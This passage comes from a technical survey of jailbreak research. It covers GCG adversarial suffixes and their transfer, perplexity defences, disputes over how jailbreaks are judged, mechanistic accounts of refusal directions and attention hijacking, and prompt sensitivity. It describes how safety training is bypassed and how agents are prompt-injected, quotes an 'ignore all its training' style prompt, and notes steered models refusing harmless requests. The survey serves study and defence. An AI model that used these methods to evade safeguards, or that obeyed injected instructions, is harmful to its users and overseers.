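AutoPrompt has the same steps but chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. Suppose the loss is 1.02, the best swap at position 1 would raise it to 1.10, and a swap at position 2 would lower it to 0.69. If AutoPrompt has picked position 1, it cannot find the improvement in that round, whereas GCG can find it with the same number of model runs. Zou and colleagues called the change "seemingly minor" and compared the methods on two open models.

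| Goal | Model | GBDA | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce one exact target string | Vicuna-7B | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Produce one exact target string | Llama 2-7B-Chat | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Comply with one request | Vicuna-7B | 4% | 95% | 99% |
| Comply with one request | Llama 2-7B-Chat | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| Comply with new requests, using one fixed suffix | Vicuna-7B | 6% | 98% | 98% |
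| Comply with new requests, using one fixed suffix | Llama 2-7B-Chat | 0% | 35% | 84% |

The better search mattered most for producing exact strings, where one wrong token counts as a failure, and for attacking Llama 2, which had more thorough safety training. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt was nearly as good at getting compliance. This suggests the choice of target explains much of the success there, since an agreeable opening is easier to force than a particular harmful sentence.

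For the last two rows, Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix that lowered the total loss over 25 requests. This universal perturbation worked nearly as well on requests that the search had not used.

Jailbreaks also did not have to preserve the prompt's meaning, a requirement that had complicated earlier text attacks. As Zou and colleagues pointed out, no added text should make a harmful request acceptable. They suspected that nobody had built such an attack earlier partly because researchers who attacked classifiers had little use for unreadable strings.

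### Do the suffixes transfer?

Zou and colleagues used open models to build suffixes, then tested them on closed models. Their introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The detailed results list the two GPT models separately and show how much the success rate depends on the number of suffixes the attacker may try.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
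|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix, built on Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success if any of several suffixes worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These figures describe models from 2023, not current ones. Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. The PaLM-2 figures also use a lenient measure, which counts an attack as successful if any of eight replies complied.

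Zou and colleagues suggested that the rate on GPT-3.5 may be high partly because they used Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies, as a source model. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer well between a model and its imitator. They proposed testing this explanation by building similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4. They also found that transfer improved during the first half of a search and then declined, even though the loss on the source models kept falling, apparently because the suffix was fitting quirks of those models.

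Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested transfer across 13 open models. They measured how much adding a suffix increased harmful replies, so that harmful replies a model gave without the suffix would not be credited to the attack. Suffixes built on the same groups of models that Zou and colleagues had used transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but on average had no effect on Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B.

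The models that resisted adversarial suffixes had all undergone preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. Models trained only to imitate examples of good behaviour refused many harmful requests, but a suffix easily made them comply. Even suffixes found by searching directly on Llama 2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes built using both Llama 2 models together, two produced no harmful replies from either model.

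That is hard to reconcile with the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama 2-7B-Chat. The studies used different judges and selections of requests, and Meade and colleagues found that results varied widely between searches. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They objected to the claim that transfer is reliable, but did not think their findings contradicted the earlier data.

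Suffixes that worked on the models without preference training mostly worked on new requests too, including requests from other collections. This made them universal perturbations, though they mostly failed to transfer to models trained differently.

### Unreadable text is easy to detect

A suffix of random-looking tokens is conspicuous, as Song and colleagues had noticed with the earlier triggers. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used a language model to measure how surprising a prompt was. For a prompt $X$ of $|X|$ tokens, the log perplexity is

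$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If a model gives each token of a short request a probability of 0.1, the score is 2.3. Appending an equal number of tokens with probabilities of 0.0001 raises the score to 5.8. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any plain request in AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests. The filter caught every suffix attack on four of five models and 99% on the fifth. A version that scored the prompt in short stretches caught every attack on all five models.

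The filter also flagged 6.3% of normal instructions on average, and the version that checked prompts in segments flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues thought rejecting that many would be untenable, and suggested checking flagged prompts further instead.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss. Attacks adapted in this way have defeated most filters for image classifiers. On text, GCG struggled to find suffixes that both jailbroke the model and had low perplexity. As the weight on perplexity grew, the suffixes soon became less effective than no suffix at all. This failure is more evidence of a weak search than of robust models, as Carlini and colleagues' brute-force test had shown for earlier methods. The filter also does little against jailbreaks in fluent language, which people and other language models can write.

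### What counts as a success

Many studies of suffixes count a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this a weak proxy because a reply can avoid refusing without being useful. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still used a list of 30 phrases as its main measure, because the list could score about 215,000 replies instantly and for free. It used a language model as a second judge.

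The stricter alternative in Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, follows the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. A language model decides whether the reply refuses, then rates its specificity $s$ and its convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5:

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal has $r=1$ and scores zero. A vague reply that does not refuse, with $s=2$ and $c=3$, scores 0.375, which is below the threshold of 0.5 and counts as a failure. It would count as a success under the phrase list. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on 50 requests and scored the results with both methods and a trained classifier. They also scored the replies to the same requests without a suffix.

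| Judge | Llama 2-7B, no suffix | Llama 2-7B, suffix | Vicuna-7B, no suffix | Vicuna-7B, suffix | Qwen3-8B, no suffix | Qwen3-8B, suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 34% | 30% | 90% | 8% | 74% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 4% | 4% | 36% | 0% | 24% |
| Graded reply | 0% | 18% | 24% | 34% | 0% | 28% |

On Vicuna, the suffix seems to add 60 percentage points by one judge and 10 by another, and those 10 points amount to only five of 50 replies. The gap was larger for an attack that translated requests into less common languages, which succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by refusal phrases and 2.7% when judged by grading. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that Nguyen and colleagues inspected, the model had only translated the request back into English.

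When automated judges disagree, human labels can help show which is wrong. Mu compared six judges with human labels, and a StrongREJECT-style grader agreed with people on 89.5% of 400 replies. The best judge, JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answers, agreed on 92.3%. In a second set, with refusals removed, human labelers marked as failures more than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge had counted as successes.

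A judge's mistakes can also distort comparisons between models. If a model truly complies with a share $\alpha$ of requests, the expected attack success rate is

$$\alpha\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Suppose two models both comply 20% of the time and the judge recognises 90% of real successes. If it miscounts 5% of one model's failures and 30% of the other's, it reports 22% and 42%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that using the same judge for both models does not prevent this.

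The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has a $1-0.99^{90}$, or about 60%, chance of working at least once in 90 independent tries. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each unaltered request 100 times, every request got at least one reply that passed the phrase test, and half got at least one that passed the grader. The same effect raises rates that count a success if any of several suffixes works, as in the 2023 transfer results.

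### Suffixes on newer models

Results on newer models depend mostly on whether the attacker can see the weights. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG directly on three open models with a fairly small search. GPT-4o judged the attack successful on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% for a Llama model with 1 billion, and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, but the models also had different makers and training, so size may not be the reason. A longer search might also have succeeded more often on the largest model.

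Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, studied a related attack in which text that an AI agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions meant to hijack it. They could check whether the agent had carried out the planted action, which avoids the dispute over judges. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on the open model Qwen3-4B. A black-box method in which one language model writes and revises readable instructions for another reached 45.2%. Instructions optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, a closed model from 2025.

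A white-box search can still find suffixes that work on many open models, though success rates vary with the model and the judge. Suffixes built on small open models now work poorly against leading closed models. Standard tests that only append a suffix may also understate what a white-box attacker can do. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that moving the adversarial tokens to another part of the prompt changed the success rate substantially.

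### A target without a reason

The GCG loss depends only on the probabilities of the target tokens. It has no term for what the suffix means, how the model recognises a harmful request or why it would normally refuse. Two suffixes with the same loss therefore rank equally in the search, even if they work in unrelated ways. The gradient shows which token swaps look promising at a given step, but it does not explain why the finished suffix works. Researchers later proposed that suffixes hijack the model's attention, a claim that the success rate alone cannot confirm or rule out.

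Zou and colleagues examined the suffixes they had found. One included a readable phrase that was roughly a request for the kind of opening the search was designed to produce, while another typical one had no such obvious purpose. They had the impression that suffixes built on more requests and more models tended to have more visible structure, but they did not measure this. They also mentioned the faint patterns in training data described by Ilyas and colleagues as a possible reason the suffixes transferred between models, but did not test it.

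The SNLI triggers had been much better explained than the suffixes, because word counts alone could predict new triggers. Zou and colleagues had no comparable way to predict a working suffix without running the search.

Later methods mainly improved the search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) groups GCG's successors by whether they change the objective, the starting point, the way they generate suffixes or where they place the tokens. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents designed new white-box searches, mostly by recombining parts of more than 30 earlier methods. Against one open-weight model, these searches succeeded on up to 80% of test requests, while the best earlier method succeeded on fewer than 50%.

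## What a suffix changes inside a language model, 2024 to 2026

To find out why suffixes work, researchers examined the activations of chat models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, first studied ordinary refusals. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared each model's average activations on the two sets.

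They took these activations at the template tokens, which chat software adds after a request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. The template tokens are the same for every request, so any difference in their activations must come from the text before them. If $\mu$ is the average activation for harmful instructions at one layer and template position, and $\nu$ is the average for harmless ones, the refusal direction is

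$$r=\mu-\nu$$

Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best on held-out instructions while changing other behaviour least. To induce refusal, they added $r$ to the activations at that layer. To prevent it, they removed the part of every activation $x$ that lies along the direction:

$$x'=x-(\hat r^\top x)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Suppose activations have only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (3, 4) and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 0) has 3 units along this direction, and removing them leaves (3.2, −2.4), which has none.

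Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that it could be dangerous. When the direction was removed, the models answered many harmful requests they had refused before, and their other abilities hardly changed. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 1.5 percentage points, although scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

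Arditi and colleagues called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results for Llama 2 suggest that "necessary" is too strong. With the direction removed, the 70-billion-parameter version complied with 62.9% of a standard set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). That fell to 4.4% with its default system prompt, so something else could apparently still make it refuse. The Qwen models complied at similar rates with and without a system prompt.

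The name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as danger. Researchers still extract it in much the same way. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracted the average activation for prompts that the model answered from the average for prompts that it refused. The result can differ from a comparison of harmful and harmless prompts whenever a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

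### How a suffix diverts attention

Arditi and colleagues also added an adversarial suffix to 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B normally refused. At the last token before the reply, the activations for these instructions pointed strongly along the refusal direction, both without a suffix and with a random suffix of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, the activations closely resembled those for harmless instructions.

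The change came at least partly through the attention heads, the units in each layer that separately compute weights over earlier tokens. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was added, they gave more weight to the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model, and said that their findings did not fully explain how suffixes work.

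Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the same effect on a much larger scale. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2-2B, each optimised on a single request, and tested each one on 741 harmful requests, for a total of nearly 900,000 prompts. The suffixes came from 300 searches and included some from intermediate steps, so they were not all independent. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

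Many suffixes also did more than make the model begin its reply by agreeing, which is all the search optimises for. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening into the reply themselves, adding one of these suffixes still raised the attack's success rate.

The researchers used attention knockout to find the route by which a suffix influences the reply. Only attention moves information between token positions, so if a token's attention weights on a stretch of text are set to zero, that text can't influence the token directly. Suppose a template token gives a weight of 0.6 to the suffix, 0.3 to the request and 0.1 to everything else. Blocking the suffix changes these weights to 0, 0.75 and 0.25, because they must still add up to 1.

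Ben-Tov and colleagues applied the knockout to 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly all of them failed when attention from the template tokens to the suffix was blocked, but blocking other routes from the suffix made them fail only occasionally. The result held when the researchers forced the reply to start with "Sure" or with filler tokens. When they supplied the full agreeable opening, blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

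They then used activation patching to test whether this route was enough to make an attack work. They paired 300 failed prompts with successful prompts for the same request, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed prompts then produced a jailbreak. Also copying the outputs for the first few tokens of the reply added only a little, so most of a suffix's effect seems to be in place before the model writes anything.

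Neither experiment shows whether the suffix works by adding information or by reducing the request's influence. The knockout removes the suffix's contribution but also gives the request more weight, as in the example above. Patching copies the whole attention output, including any reduction in the request's influence.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured each part's share with what they called a dominance score. Let $Y$ be the total attention output at the last template token in some layer, and $Y_T$ the part of it that comes from a group of tokens $T$. The score is

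$$D_T=\frac{Y_T^\top Y}{\|Y\|^2}$$

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix scores 12/16, or 0.75, and the request scores 4/16, or 0.25. The scores for all parts of the prompt always add up to 1.

One study compared suffixes found by greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) with random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, and forceful handwritten instructions, some of which were jailbreaks themselves. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times as much influence on the last token of the chat template as the others did. In one successful attack, the request's influence on that token faded from the early layers onwards, and the suffix became the main influence in the later layers. The model could still answer the request because each token of the reply can attend directly to the request.

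Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest, and a smaller test on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave 0.62. The pattern remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at prompts the model had refused, so the score wasn't merely a sign that the model was about to comply. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained. The suffixes found by search were also unusually dominant after harmless requests, where there is no refusal to prevent, so dominance can't be the same as suppressing refusal.

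Attention to adversarial tokens also depends on their position. When Eddoubi and colleagues put the tokens before the request instead of after it, the tokens received less attention in the later layers and more in the earlier ones during successful attacks on a Llama model. This doesn't directly contradict the knockout results, because they measured attention from the opening of the reply, not from the template tokens. But it suggests that heavy attention in the later layers is partly specific to suffixes.

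Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the attention account to build a defence. For every prompt, harmful or not, they picked out the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens and cut each to a tenth of its strength. They tested this on 1,500 attack prompts per model, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defence. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

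| Model | Attack success, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half on every model, and ordinary performance dropped slightly. This is good evidence that the strong attention links help cause the jailbreak, but weaker evidence that the defence would last, because the attack prompts came from searches against undefended models.

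### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

The dominance score describes what a suffix does, but success also depends on the request. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested whether a suffix built for one request works on another when the two requests are similar. They also tested three measures based on the refusal direction.

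Researchers used greedy coordinate gradient to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tested each suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 combinations per model. A language model judged the replies, and its labels matched a research assistant's on 98.65% of 2,000 sampled replies.

Let $a$ be the activation at the end of the prompt without a suffix and $a_s$ the activation with one. With the refusal direction scaled to length one, the three measures are

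$$\text{refusal connectivity}=\hat r^\top a\qquad\qquad\text{suffix push}=\hat r^\top a-\hat r^\top a_s$$

$$\text{orthogonal shift}=\big\|\big(a_s-(\hat r^\top a_s)\hat r\big)-\big(a-(\hat r^\top a)\hat r\big)\big\|$$

Refusal connectivity is how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction. Suffix push is how far the suffix moves the activation back along that direction, and orthogonal shift is how far it moves the activation perpendicular to it. In the earlier example, $\hat r$ was (0.6, 0.8) and the request's activation was (5, 0), so its connectivity is 3. If a suffix moves the activation to (3, −1), its component along the refusal direction falls to 1, so the push is 2. The orthogonal shift is 1.

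Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to predict which combinations would succeed, first from each measure alone and then from all three together. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the log-odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation. For suffix push alone on Qwen, the coefficient is 2.59, so a rise of one standard deviation would take an attack's chance of success from 1% to about 12%.

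| Measure | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity, alone | 0.31* | −1.54 | 0.08* | 0.07* |
| Refusal connectivity, with the others | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* |
| Suffix push, alone | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Suffix push, with the others | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, alone | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift, with the others | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

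*Not statistically significant.

Suffix push was the strongest predictor of success on every model except Vicuna, where refusal connectivity mattered more when the regression included all three measures. Connectivity alone was significant only for Vicuna. Orthogonal shift alone predicted success, but in the joint regression its effect was smaller and changed sign on two models. It seems to have predicted success mainly because suffixes that move an activation far in one direction tend to move it in others too.

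The definition of push helps explain the change in connectivity. Push is the starting level of the refusal direction minus its final level, so when the regression holds push fixed, higher connectivity means a higher final level. Together, the two measures mostly capture how much of the refusal direction remains after the suffix, and the attack is more likely to succeed when less remains.

Similarity between requests mattered little. Ball and colleagues measured it with each model's own activations and with a separate model of sentence meaning. Both measures had a positive and statistically significant effect, but similarity accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in outcomes. The three refusal measures and their interactions accounted for 69% on Qwen, 59% on Llama 2, 50% on Vicuna and 19% on Llama 3.2. Some suffixes failed on the request the search had built them for but succeeded on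 others.

Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen more often than suffixes built on Qwen transferred to Llama 3.2. Push again predicted success for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. In the other direction, too few suffixes succeeded for any measure to reach statistical significance.

These are correlations, and Ball and colleagues measured the activations just before the reply, so a large push may be an early sign that the model will comply as much as a cause. When they reworded requests, versions more aligned with the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, consistent with the account, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. The push also does not explain why a particular string of tokens produces it. Arditi, Ben-Tov and Ball, each with colleagues, also used their findings to build stronger attacks.

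### Attribution graphs of jailbreaks

An attribution graph is meant to reveal steps that researchers didn't think to look for, unlike attention weights and the refusal direction, which they choose in advance to measure. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method for building these graphs that replaces parts of a model with a network of more interpretable features. The graph's nodes are the features active on one prompt, and its links estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones and to the output. Additional error nodes represent whatever the replacement network failed to reproduce.

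Anthropic researchers applied the method to a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a request for bomb-making instructions with the word "bomb" hidden in the first letters of other words. The model wrote the word, began to comply, and refused in its next sentence. According to the graph, it had produced the word letter by letter without forming the concept. Even after writing "bomb", the model did not connect the word with the request to make something. When the researchers activated a feature for making bombs at that point, the model could refuse at once. Without that change, the pressure to finish a grammatical sentence helped delay the refusal.

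Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined a version that failed, in which the letters of "bomb" were only spaced out. They expected the refusal to come from the model recognising a request to make a bomb, but found no feature specific to that idea driving it. In the graph, the verb seemed to matter little, so they asked how to detect a bomb, with the word spaced out in the same way. The model refused this harmless request too.

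The graph had led to a correct and surprising prediction, but it didn't explain the refusal. When Chen and Lindsey traced the harmful-request features back further, they mostly reached error nodes. They suggested that the spaced-out word resembled jailbreaks from the model's training, but said they had no direct evidence for this. The method also doesn't trace what sets the attention weights, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found much of a suffix's effect.

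Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, 2026) built attribution graphs on Llama 2-7B for 30 pairs of prompts, each pairing a harmless "clean" prompt with a jailbreak attempt. The attempts used ordinary language, such as role-play or a sudden change of subject, so the results may not carry over to suffixes found by search.

They compared each pair of graphs in four ways. The first measure counted features that the attack suppressed, the second counted features that appeared only under attack, and the third compared the graphs' overall make-up. The fourth, path rerouting, is the average percentage change in the weights of the 20 strongest chains of links in the clean graph, where a chain's weight is the product of its links' strengths. For example, a chain with link strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 for the clean prompt has a weight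 of 0.20. If the attack lowers the second strength to 0.1, the weight falls to 0.05, a change of 75%.

Only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded. Path rerouting correlated with success at 0.461 (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.722). The other three correlations lay between −0.127 and 0.210 and were not significant. Wagle and colleagues concluded that successful jailbreaks redirect computation around safety features rather than merely switching them off.

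The evidence for that conclusion is weak, partly because few attacks succeeded and partly because the clean and attacked prompts usually differed in topic and wording as well as intent. In one pair, the clean prompt asked for an explanation of photosynthesis and the attacked prompt told the model to ignore all its training. Any difference between the two graphs therefore mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of asking for something else. The correlation also came mostly from prompts that shifted from a harmless topic to a harmful one. It was 0.865 among ten such prompts, three of which succeeded. A harmless prompt that shifted from cooking to chemistry might reroute the computation just as much, and comparing the two kinds of prompt would show whether rerouting is related to jailbreaks.

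An appendix describes the same analysis on 500 more pairs, whose clean and attacked prompts were about unrelated subjects. The attacks succeeded 42 times, but path rerouting was exactly zero for every pair. The measure depends on chains that both graphs share, and these graphs shared almost nothing. Wagle and colleagues fairly describe this as a limit of the measure rather than evidence against rerouting, but the larger sample therefore could not confirm the correlation found in the smaller one.

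They also tested whether the new features caused the jailbreaks. For each of the four successful attacks, they switched off the three most active features that had appeared under attack, and all four attacks still worked. The abstract's claim that targeted interventions improved robustness contradicts the paper's results.

Wagle and colleagues interpret the lack of change after switching off three features as a sign that a jailbreak spreads its effect over many features. That may be right, but a poor choice of features would explain the result equally well. The three features held only about 15% of the activation that had appeared under attack, a very active feature may have little influence on the output, and the graphs covered only the model's early layers.

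### One direction or many?

Better evidence against a single direction comes from refusal itself. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. It found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone contains every sum

$$\lambda_1b_1+\lambda_2b_2+\dots+\lambda_nb_n\qquad\text{with every }\lambda_i\ge0$$

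where the directions $b_i$ are at right angles to each other. Tests of 256 directions drawn from each cone confirmed that removing them one at a time could prevent refusal. If refusal depended on one direction only, removing another at right angles to it shouldn't have this effect. The result doesn't prove that there are five separate mechanisms, because removing one direction in an early layer can change the others in later layers.

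Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted one for each of 11 kinds and found that refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals due to missing information or ability. Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because all the refusals share a core of features, while other features are specific to each kind and affect how the model words its refusal.

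*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction and refusal mainly at the template tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal, so a model can comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. This separation could explain a conflict that Arditi and colleagues had noticed. The suffix they tested strongly suppressed the refusal direction, but an earlier study had found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

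The single-direction and distributed accounts are therefore more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Five dimensions are still very few among the thousands in a model's activations. Many features and attention heads may contribute to classifying a request and determining the response, while the result appears in only a few dimensions just before the reply. A suffix could then work by disrupting any of several earlier steps, and each disruption would appear there as a shift away from refusal. If so, the refusal direction is a good way to tell whether a suffix has worked, but it reveals little about which step the suffix disrupted.

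Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how an adversarial suffix shifts a model's activations along 1,036 directions, each representing a pair of opposite concepts such as honesty and deception. To find each direction, they had language models write pairs of stories about the two concepts and took the difference between the average activations. They then compared activations just before the reply with and without the suffix. The largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets, but also towards exploiting flaws in a scoring system, which is odd for an ordinary harmful request. Some overlap is to be expected among over a thousand directions, and Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading on one can come from a related one.

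They also steered the models' activations against the shifts that the suffixes had caused. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced the average harmfulness score of the replies from 0.527 to 0.079. Steering along random directions reduced it to 0.377, so part of the drop came from disturbing the activations, but most of it depended on the choice of directions. On Llama 3.1-8B, the score fell only from 0.340 to 0.201, compared with 0.332 for random directions. The choice of directions mattered there too, but more than half of the attack's effect remained. The steered models refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests.

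## Rewording and unreadable prompts, 2021 to 2026

Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed in 2023 that formatting alone can change a language model's output. Other researchers then built measures of this sensitivity. PromptSensiScore, from 2024, compares every pair of equivalent prompts for a question and calculates the share in which the model gets one right and the other wrong. If a model answers correctly with 9 of 12 equivalent prompts, 27 of the 66 pairs have one right and one wrong answer, so the question scores 0.41. The final score is the average over all questions.

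A score like this measures how often answers change, but not why they change. Two papers from 2026 offer explanations.

### The distance between equivalent prompts

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the representations $h_0$ and $h_1$ that a model computes for two prompts with the same meaning. They applied the straight-line approximation behind the fast gradient sign method to the log-probability of the next token $y$:

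$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^\top(h_1-h_0)$$

The right-hand side can never be larger than the length of the gradient times the distance between the representations, which gives an approximate upper bound:

$$|\Delta\log\pi(y\mid h)|\;\lesssim\;\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\|$$

Suppose the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5. If rewording shifts the representation by (3, 4), a distance of 5, the bound and the predicted change are both 2.5. If it shifts the representation by (4, −3), the distance and the bound are the same, but the predicted change is zero. A large change in the output is therefore possible when the bound is high, but not necessarily likely.

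Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 open models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2-3B, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the late ones, but the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero to about 70. The bound rose across the layers of all 11 models. An image classifier they trained for comparison instead moved pictures of the same class closer together through the first three of its four stages. Liu and Chu concluded that language models are sensitive because they push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

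The comparison is uneven, though, because Liu and Chu scaled only the image classifier's vectors to length one. Vectors of that length can be at most 2 apart, so a distance of 70 means that the language models' vectors were not scaled this way. A language model's vectors also tend to get longer as each layer adds to them. If two vectors grow ten times longer while the angle between them stays the same, they end up ten times further apart, so some of the growth in distance may have nothing to do with meaning.

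The approximation also leaves out curvature, the change in the gradient between the two representations. The first missing term grows with the square of the distance. If the second derivative along the path is 0.2, that term is ½ × 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.025 at a distance of 0.5, a tenth of the bound in the example. At a distance of 5 it is 2.5, as large as the bound. The approximation is therefore least reliable in the late layers, where the distances are greatest. Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms.

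They used a form of activation patching to test whether the distance matters causally. At a chosen layer, they replaced one prompt's activations with those of its equivalent, let the model finish, and compared the result with the equivalent prompt's own output. On Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability without patching was 2.49, or a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they patched a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 when they patched halfway through, and 0.73 when they patched three-quarters of the way through.

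This result was close to guaranteed. Copying every activation at a layer would make the two outputs identical, so the copy presumably covered only the last position. Copying at a later layer leaves fewer layers in which attention can bring in information about the old wording from other positions.

In most cases, typos moved the representation furthest of the edits measured, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. A reader would barely notice the typos, but they break words into different tokens. The results for word order are unclear, because the paper's main text and appendix conflict on whether changing token order matters more than replacing words with synonyms.

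Liu and Chu also found that in nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the answer's score than the question did. Some of their 12 templates end with "Answer:", which prompts the model to reply with a letter immediately, while others end after the list of options. A model that is about to write a full sentence will give the letter a low probability, even if the sentence would give the same answer. Some of the sensitivity they measured may therefore reflect how the reply begins rather than which answer the model chooses.

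### Splitting an answer into interactions

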